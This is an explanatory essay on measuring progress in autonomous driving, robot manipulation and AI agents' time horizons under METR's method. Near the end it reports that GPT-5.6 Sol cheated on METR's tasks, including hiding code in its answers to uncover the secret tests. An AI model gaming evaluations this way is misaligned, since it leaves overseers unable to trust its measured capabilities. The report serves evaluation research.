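Police and firefighters sometimes have to help as well. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site summarising TechCrunch's reporting, describes a Waymo that got stuck on Interstate 280 during a grass fire in August 2025. The highway patrol was sending traffic back the way it had come, but the car couldn't go back. A remote worker called 911, and an officer spent about half an hour moving the car. According to the same summary, officers in Atlanta and Nashville also had to deal with stopped or misplaced robotaxis in early 2026. Waymo's crash record and staff costs don't include this work, which the public pays for.

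### What disengagement reports measure

California has long required companies to count disengagements, one kind of human help in which a test car's safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announces the latest results, for the year to 30 November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles. According to a California State Assembly paper, nearly half of those miles were driverless.

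The DMV says it didn't design the disengagement reports for comparing companies, though people often rank companies by miles per disengagement. If one company records a disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet roads and another records one every 2,000 miles in a crowded city centre, the second may well have the better system. A cautious safety driver also takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. And a company can improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

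Disengagement reports also leave out most of the driving that matters now. A company doesn't have to report disengagements once it has a permit to deploy its cars, and Waymo's commercial cars have no safety driver to disengage them anyway. By the Assembly's count, Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023.

In February 2026 the DMV proposed to replace disengagements with other measures. Companies would report crashes, failures of the driving system, traffic violations noted by police, and times when a driverless car gets stuck. They would also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking would count as hard if it exceeded about half the strength of gravity for at least half a second and slowed the car by about 7 miles per hour or more.

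The number of stuck cars would be the most useful new figure for judging autonomy because, together with mileage, it would show how often a car needs someone to rescue it. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules it later adopted widen data reporting and set standards for remote staff. They also let local officials declare an emergency zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. Such zones should reduce the number of robotaxis at fires and crime scenes, but they rely on people to tell the cars where the trouble is.

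### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's cars had covered about 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October 2026, roughly 1% of Waymo's total at the end of June. They drove at low speeds and stayed off highways.

That distance is enough only for a rough comparison of injuries. On the Austin streets where Waymo operates, average human drivers would have about ten injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have one or two. Tesla's record could in principle show which rate its cars are closer to. But slow driving makes injuries less likely for any driver, so Tesla would need a human benchmark from equally slow streets. Human drivers would be expected to have only about half a serious-injury crash over that distance, so even a perfect record would prove very little about serious injuries. RAND calculated that a car must drive 3.9 million miles without a single injury to show that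 it is no worse than human drivers nationally, and Tesla's total is also short of that.

Some of Tesla's robotaxis have crashed while a remote worker was controlling them. These crashes should count against the service, since it needed a person to drive and that person crashed, but arguably not against the software, which wasn't driving. They are also evidence that Tesla uses remote driving, which SAE International does not treat as automation and the city-taxi definition excludes.

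The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin. An investigation isn't a finding of fault. Tesla's supporters can reasonably say that Waymo also once had only a few million driverless miles, and that its good record came later. That is a reason to wait for Tesla's evidence, but not to assume it will look like Waymo's.

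### Is driving solved?

The table applies the three definitions proposed earlier to Waymo's service, the best available. "Unknown" means the company has not published the figure needed to decide.

| | City taxi | National service | Any road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating conditions** | Met on city streets | Unmet: no freeways, no ordinary snow | Unmet |
| **Human help** | Met, if Waymo's description of its remote staff is accurate | Unknown: needs the rate of requests | Unmet: the cars still ask for advice |
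| **Failure rate** | Injury crashes: met. Abandoned trips: unknown | Unmet: no comparison for freeways | Unmet |
| **Cost or speed** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Overall** | **Partly met** | **Unmet** | **Unmet** |

The freeway ban doesn't change the city taxi's result for operating conditions, because the definition requires only a mapped area of one city. The ban does make some journeys slower, which could affect the result in the last row. The national service fails on snow as well as freeways. Waymo says the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rate nor the human one includes driving in snow.

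Waymo could settle the open question in the city-taxi column without improving its cars. It would have to publish the share of trips that its cars fail to complete and the cost of providing a ride, including remote staff, rescue crews and empty miles. If those figures and its journey times fell within the limits set earlier, the city-taxi problem would be solved by a definition that many people would have thought demanding in 2018.

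## Robots: from demonstration to dependable work

Waymo's injury record is convincing because it covers hundreds of millions of miles. There is much less evidence about robots that handle objects, and a lot of it consists of videos and tests with a few dozen attempts. Knowing roughly how these robots learn makes that evidence easier to judge.

### How a robot learns a chore

Training usually starts with people steering a robot through the chore while a computer records the camera images and the movements. They may use two copies of the robot, moving one by hand while the other mirrors it, or wear a virtual-reality headset. People record the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times, according to Holson, who set the household chores described earlier. Brooks quotes him in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay.

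Engineers then use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model. This is one neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "open the fridge door", and puts out movements. It usually starts as a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can recognise a fridge before it has ever opened one. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average, over all the recordings, of

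log P(next movements | recent images, joint positions, instruction),

which means making the movements in the recordings as probable as possible.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, including 860 million in the part that produces movements. It uses up to four cameras and produces 50 small movements at a time, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a newer set.

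Finally, the robot practises the chore by itself. People mark which attempts succeeded and sometimes take over to correct it, and further training makes the successful movements more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence claimed that its November 2025 model, trained this way, could double a robot's throughput, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025).

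Practice also produces many clumsy attempts. Ai and colleagues keep these and label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask it for a score of 5, no mistakes, and a pace near that of the fastest recordings. To test the labels, they trained eight models to fold laundry, one with labels and one without on each of the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the human recordings. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the extra data could make the models without labels worse.

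In another test, they removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks. This hurt performance on new chores much more than removing a random 20%. The result supports the optimists' view that varied experience helps robots with new tasks, at least for short chores such as wiping a pair of headphones.

### Where it breaks

A robot that learns from recordings of human operators is limited by what those recordings contain. Holson points out that operators can't feel forces through the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel but not to turn a small screw.

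Models can also learn habits that override the instruction. In Physical Intelligence's recordings, people clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite, older models did poorly, but π0.7 did much better. Moving food from a microwave to a fridge was harder for π0.7, because the company had only recorded food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. For this task, π0.7 needed a second model that generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

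Robots are also less reliable on new tasks. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. At those rates, a robot would complete three new tasks in a row only 22% to 51% of the time.

Some failures come from a robot's hardware rather than its learning. The newsletter The Neuron reports that Physical Intelligence's robot failed one of Holson's laundry challenges because its gripper was too wide for the shirt sleeve.

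### Questions to ask about a robot video

In one of the best-known demonstrations of π0.7, a robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. An early version succeeded 5% of the time, and rewording the instructions raised this to 95%, according to *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a press interview reposted by BusinessGhana. The other answers in the table come from Ai and colleagues.

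| Question | Why it matters | The air fryer |
|---|---|---|
| Was a person steering? | Remote control can look like autonomy | Nobody moved the arms, but at first a person told the robot each step |
| At what speed did it run? | An editor can speed up the video | Kitchen tasks of this kind took up to five minutes |
| How many attempts did it take? | A video may show the only success | About 20 per success at first, later about one |
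| Were the room and objects new? | The robot may have practised there | The room was new, and the company's robot data had no examples of the task |
| How often did someone step in? | Help costs money | At every step at first, later not at all |

A clip of one success would look the same whether the robot succeeded 5% or 95% of the time. The rewording also shows that the robot already had the necessary skills, but an expert had to find the words that brought them out, so someone at home with a new air fryer might get a success rate closer to 5%.

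The spoken coaching resembles the remote advice that Waymo's cars receive, but it was temporary. The researchers used the coaching sessions to train another model to give the step-by-step instructions, and the robot then did about as well as with a live coach. A person still has to coach the robot through each new long task, because just asking it to cook a sweet potato, for example, doesn't work.

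It is hard to say how new the task was. Similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other laboratories, and Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure what is new to a model with so much training data. Ashwin Balakrishna, one of the researchers, said in an interview that he had bought a gear set at random to test the robot with, and was surprised by what the model could do.

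### What the tests found

Physical Intelligence's most striking result is that its model π0.7 folded shirts in 80% of attempts with a pair of heavy industrial arms on which the company had never recorded any laundry folding. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots, each made three attempts with the same arms and no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. With only 30 human attempts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the two rates are only roughly equal. The operators were also steering a robot, and people do much worse at that than at folding shirts by hand.

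Other laboratories have run their own tests on real robots. *LM-X* (2026) compares a new model with Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, giving all three the same number of demonstrations of each task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tests a model called VLAct on objects that were not in its training data. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a cheap standard set-up that other laboratories can copy, and uses it to test seven models in more than 800 attempts. The seven include ACT, a small model that isn't built on a vision-language model.

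| Test | Tasks | Attempts | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LM-X* | Seven tasks on four kinds of robot | 140 per model | 73.5% | GR00T 50.7%, π0.5 36.4% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Long tasks with unfamiliar objects | 10 per task | 82.5%, weighted | 47.5% without the extra training |
| *VLA-REPLICA*, ACT only | Ten simple tasks, such as putting bread on a plate | 50 | 18% | 8% in 40 attempts under changed conditions |

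In the first two tests, the researchers compared their own model with others and probably knew best how to set up their own. LM-X's lead over GR00T is still too large to be luck. Results for single tasks are much less certain. On one task, GR00T beat LM-X by 10 percentage points, a difference of only two attempts out of 20. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

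VLA-REPLICA comes closest to an independent comparison. ACT's low score is weak evidence of how well the best current models perform, but it shows how much a small change in conditions can matter. ACT folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions and in none of five under changed ones.

Simulations allow many more attempts. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 averaged a 24% success rate on simulated tasks it had not trained on. In sample episodes, it closed a microwave but failed to close a laptop. Even on tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the task. Each task's rate hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test, so a user could at least learn which tasks to avoid. Physical Intelligence called π0.5 "far from perfect" when it announced the model.

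Simulated scores also depend on who runs the test. *RoboSeed* (2026) compares official scores with new runs. On 15 of its 50 tasks, a model called LingBot averaged 84% in the official results and 51% in the new runs. Its success rate at passing a block from one hand to the other fell from 95% to 5%. Another model, OpenWAM, averaged 93% officially and 91% in the new runs. LingBot's official results may have been unusually favourable, or the people repeating the test may have got a setting wrong. OpenWAM did just as well when the simulator randomised the scenes, but this tests how it handles unfamiliar conditions only if its training had not included the same kind of variation.

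Success rates also don't measure speed. Physical Intelligence's robot was much slower than a person at most of Holson's chores. π0.7 later folded laundry and built boxes faster than the company's specialised models, but Ai and colleagues don't compare its speed with that of a person working by hand.

Holson's list resembles a household competition, with medals for each chore. But Physical Intelligence could practise the announced chores and film the results itself. A stricter contest would put every robot in an unfamiliar home and score a fixed number of attempts.

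### The dispute over robot hands

Brooks predicts that robot hands will remain far inferior to human ones beyond 2036, partly because machine learning lacks data on touch. In his 2025 essay, he argues that it succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways of recording them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

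Brooks thinks dexterity depends on this missing information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a Swedish experiment he cites, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

He also thinks robots learn the wrong thing. Most models learn which movement to make in response to the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

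His third objection is that walking robots are dangerous when they fall. They balance using powerful motors, and in a fall their metal limbs can swing hard into anyone nearby. Doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it eight times as heavy, so Brooks estimates that its motors must put in eight times as much energy. Toppling over releases 16 times as much energy, because the heavier body also falls from twice the height. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

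Brooks has a commercial interest too. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why the company bothers when humanoids will soon take over. Holson also works there.

The best reply to the touch argument came three months after the essay, when Physical Intelligence's robot attempted some of Holson's chores. Brooks had picked two of them, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, to show how far robots had to go. The robot failed at the shirt because its gripper was too wide, but it cleaned the gripper successfully. It worked by sight alone, and it handled keys and socks with only two fingers. Holson says in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that he had expected the keys and socks to require hands with many fingers. Touch and human-like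 fingers are evidently less necessary for such chores than he and Brooks had thought.

This does not answer Brooks's point about things a robot can't see. A reader of his essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that a person without touch could not reach into a bag's inner pocket and pull out the right object, and that factory workers do this kind of thing all the time.

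Another reader compared robots with language models, which mastered language without experiencing the things that words refer to, something sceptics had long said was impossible. Brooks admits that their success surprised him too, which is a good reason to doubt anyone's confidence about which data a robot needs. But the same reader noted that the web provided a huge supply of text, while nobody has a similar supply of data on handling objects. Videos of people may help. The Neuron reports that adding them roughly doubled Physical Intelligence's results in situations that only the videos covered.

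The objection about learning the wrong thing already looks weaker. One part of π0.7 chooses the next step and another generates an image of the desired result, so the model does more than turn the latest sensor readings into movements. But its only sensor inputs are camera images and joint positions, so it can't use touch to adjust the plan.

The shirt-folding test gives Brooks some support. Expert operators failed about one time in five at a job most adults can do by hand. They had never folded a shirt with those arms, so inexperience explains part of these failures. The heavy arms, simple grippers and missing sense of touch probably explain much of the rest, and a better model can't fully make up for them.

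Developers mostly accept the danger of falls and propose to manage it. A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics replied that factories already keep dangerous robots in separate work areas, and that a humanoid safe enough to work outside them was 24 months away on a "conservative timeline", which would be September 2027. Cutting the power with an emergency stop button can itself make a balancing robot fall over. Brooks noted in January 2026 that many companies were making their robots lighter. This reduces the danger, but a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed.

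Brooks's prediction is also hard to test. He says that robots' dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be "pathetic", but he doesn't say what level of dexterity would prove him wrong. A fixed test would be fairer to both sides. For example, a robot might have to succeed in 99 attempts out of 100 at taking a match from a box and lighting it within seven seconds, or at finding a named object in a closed bag.

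### Robots at work

Physical Intelligence's partners already use its models for paid work. The company says that a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics ran by itself 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, and that a robot from Ultra Robotics packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) repeats both unchecked figures from the company's February 2026 post.

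If 92% refers to working time, a person had to help for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after 12 robots if no two needed help at once, but fewer in practice. Weave says on Physical Intelligence's website that the number of interventions by its remote specialists has improved, along with folding speed and quality. The warehouse figure works out at one item every 22 seconds, but we can't judge whether that is fast without knowing how quickly a person packs the same items.

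Some developers are more cautious than their investors. Two months before the laundry figures came out, Weave's chief executive, Kaan Dogrusoz, said that humanoids were "not yet well defined products" and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Agility's chief technology officer said his company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid do useful work. Brooks, who quotes both from The Wall Street Journal, added that humanoids' batteries lasted only minutes and that people had to pick the robots up after a fall. These remarks date from around the start of 2026, and some of the machines may have improved since.

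Older robots have worked far longer on narrower jobs. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, a factory robot made by his previous company, had 35,236 hours on its clock when its owner shut it down in late 2025, equal to about four years of continuous running. That running time shows that a robot arm can last, but not how often this one failed or needed help.

The newer models are reaching more users. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers adapt its models to their own robots, with the models running in a data centre. Running them can be expensive, since in the company's tests π0.7 needed one of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, plus four more to generate its goal pictures.

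In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) estimates that a technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine of reliability. This is a rule of thumb from his career, but robot companies could test it with far less testing than car companies need to measure their rate of fatal crashes. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 attempts without a failure would be good evidence of 99.9% reliability under the same conditions. At 165 items an hour, a warehouse robot would make that many attempts in about 18 hours.

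## Comparing the speed of progress across kinds of task

A car's miles between crashes, a robot's success rate with laundry and a program's score on a mathematics test have no common unit, so comparing them doesn't show which field is moving fastest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring every task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to give each AI agent a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person and still be completed by the agent with a stated probability, usually 50%.

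### How a time horizon works

The METR group collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a particular kind of file from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about 8 hours. Paid professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the group averaged their successful times. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the group fitted a curve to its results:

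log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The term log₂(h / t) counts the doublings between the task's length and the horizon. This is the Rasch formula used earlier for benchmark scores, with human time standing in for difficulty.

On METR's tasks the slope averages about 0.6, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Raising the odds from even (50% success) to 4 to 1 (80% success) therefore takes ln(4)/0.6, or about 2.3 halvings, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. For 99% success, the odds are 99 to 1 and the same calculation gives 7.7 halvings, which makes the horizon about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon.

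According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work alone. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so 50% doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

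### A simpler model, and a harder question

If an agent can do an 8-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour one, which may be just two 8-hour tasks in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered with a model borrowed from radioactive decay. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, so that

p = (1/2)^(t / h).

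If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The table applies both models to an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Success rate required | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Ord's constant failure rate |
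|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 71 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Ord's model predicts a higher success rate than METR's curve on short tasks and a lower one on long tasks. On a 16-hour task, METR's curve gives this agent a 23% chance of success, and Ord's model gives it 6%.

Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the rate change as a task goes on. The rate seemed to fall for every AI model tested. The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, with seven models favouring each, but the two differ greatly at high success rates. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, which would be less than four seconds for the agent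 in the table. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Even the apparent fall in the failure rate may come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. Its average success rate would be 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute ones. At both lengths it fails nearly all the hard tasks and passes most of the easy ones, but the averages alone would suggest that it almost stops failing after the first 100 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish a mix of easy and hard tasks from a failure rate that falls within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help, and in METR's data they gave no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For five leading models in the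 older data, they suggested that failure rates rise, though only under assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore can't use METR's chart to find how long a task it can handle.

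### Ten fields on one scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examines whether software is a special case. It compares nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. The benchmarks include tests of programming, competition mathematics, science questions, computer use and video.

For many benchmarks, only an overall percentage is published, and one number can't determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take a person one minute and half take 16, a horizon of four minutes predicts 77% success on the short tasks and 23% on the long ones. An agent that scores 50% overall therefore gets a horizon of four minutes.

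The assumed slope affects the estimated horizon more when a score is far from 50%. If every task takes ten minutes and an agent scores 90%, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 127 minutes, while a slope of 1.2 gives 36 minutes. METR found that assuming a slope made horizons appear to grow too fast on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a steep slope. Where separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions were available, METR estimated the slope along with the horizon.

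For Tesla, METR used a website that gathers owners' reports of how far their cars go between disengagements. It converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and applied a constant failure rate, as Ord does. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes.

Software, mathematics and science questions had fairly similar horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs or websites as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's driving improved more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or 52%. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

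Inaccurate mouse clicks explain part of the weakness in computer use. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs from screenshots, reports such clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. But agents did just as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at it, so better clicking might not be enough.

METR warned that the results for individual fields were noisy and that the general pattern was more reliable. Some of the human times were rough estimates, and those for mathematics relied on one researcher timing himself on some problems. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind, so its trend could not be checked against another. METR also expected all the benchmarks to be easier than real work, because developers can cheaply run and score benchmark tasks and therefore train on similar ones. People may also build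 benchmarks in fields that are about to advance, which would make progress look faster everywhere. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the comparison.

### Why watching a video doesn't fit

Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of 1 and 45 minutes, the slope relating its success to video length was only about 0.14. METR considers a time horizon meaningless when most models have a slope below 0.25. Extending the trend would give Gemini a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that doesn't mean it could do 17 hours of visual work.

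Questions about longer videos aren't necessarily harder. Someone who wants to know the colour of a coat in one scene only needs to see it once, whether the film lasts two minutes or two hours. To check whether irrelevant footage was obscuring a real effect of length on difficulty, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions with the relevant parts of each video marked. It still found little or no relation between the length of those parts and the model's success.

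Human time is also a doubtful measure for much of machine perception because tasks that are quick for people can be hard for models. A person can count a stack of blocks in seconds, but the models in the BabyVision tests mostly could not do it at all. Ord makes the same point about simple spatial reasoning. A model might have a horizon of several hours in software and still fail at some things people see at a glance, so a longer software horizon is little evidence of how well it sees.

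### What the different speeds imply

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, since log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6. At four months per doubling, computer use would need about 23 months to reach the level that software had in 2025. If an agent could handle two-minute computer tasks in March 2025, a later one could handle 100-minute tasks in about February 2027. Software would have improved by the same factor in the meantime, so the gap would still be 50-fold. Computer use would stay about two years behind unless its doubling time became shorter than software's.

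A 100-fold gain in driving, which is two nines of reliability per mile, requires 6.6 doublings. At 0.6 doublings a year, that would take about eleven years, until the middle of 2036. Karpathy roughly recalls gaining two or three nines in five years at Tesla, which implies a much faster pace.

The eleven years are an extrapolation for Tesla's driver-assistance system, not a forecast of when cars will be able to drive alone. Waymo's cars already do so in some cities. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but lacked the data to include it. Tesla owners also choose when to switch the system on, and may leave it off on roads where they expect trouble.

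The horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. If only injury crashes count, Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles gives its cars a 50% horizon of about 34,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. That is not evidence that Waymo's software is thousands of times more capable than a programming agent. Growth rates are easier to compare across fields than horizons.

METR's OSWorld data end in March 2025 and February 2027 has not arrived, so the two-year estimate for computer use is still a projection. A high score on the original OSWorld would not be enough to confirm it. If every task on a test took people two minutes, a 50-minute horizon would predict a score of 94% and a 100-minute horizon 97%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference. A proper check requires tasks that take people an hour or two, with measured human times.

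Comparing results on a newer test, such as OSWorld 2.0, with METR's horizons also requires full scoring, in which an agent gets credit only for finishing a task. Partial scoring gives credit for steps along the way. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each one but stops at its first failure. It finishes the task 35% of the time but completes 59% of the steps on average. Under METR's formula, the partial score would give a horizon about three times as long as the full score would. If horizons double every four months, a switch from full to partial scoring between two tests could therefore look like six months of progress.

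### Software horizons reach the end of the ruler

METR revised its software tests in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR reports that the doubling time for AI models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, which raises the growth in a year from almost fivefold to sevenfold. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The AI models were the same, and most of the change came from the choice of tasks and from chance. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the others.

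In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter, and tried other reasonable analyses. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released the month before, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

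When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed the 50% horizon toward longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

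The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for them. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed much of that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so part of the rapid growth in those years probably came from the tasks being similarly difficult. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. For longer tasks, *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range that decided the results for most of 2025.

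A more serious problem is measuring the most capable models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeded at everything, a horizon of 2,000 hours would fit the results at least as well as one of 20. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which is why its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that of the leading model two months earlier, but that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical accident. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

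In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The next month GPT-5.6 Sol showed how little control was left. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it hid code in its trial answers to find out what the secret tests contained. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

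| Treatment of the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference worth a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling. METR stood behind none of the three. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

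METR responded to the ceiling by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced them on 20 November, and its full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

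### Test tasks and real work

Test tasks leave out much of what makes real jobs difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on the METR group's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, so the tasks seldom require judgment about what is worth doing. They involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

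His conclusion is too strong, because Kwa and colleagues at METR did test some of this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular time horizon.

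People complete tasks much faster when they know the project. When METR tried issues from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project. METR advises thinking of its 2-hour tasks as ones that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. In January 2026 one of the main researchers behind the original paper complained, in a note published by METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

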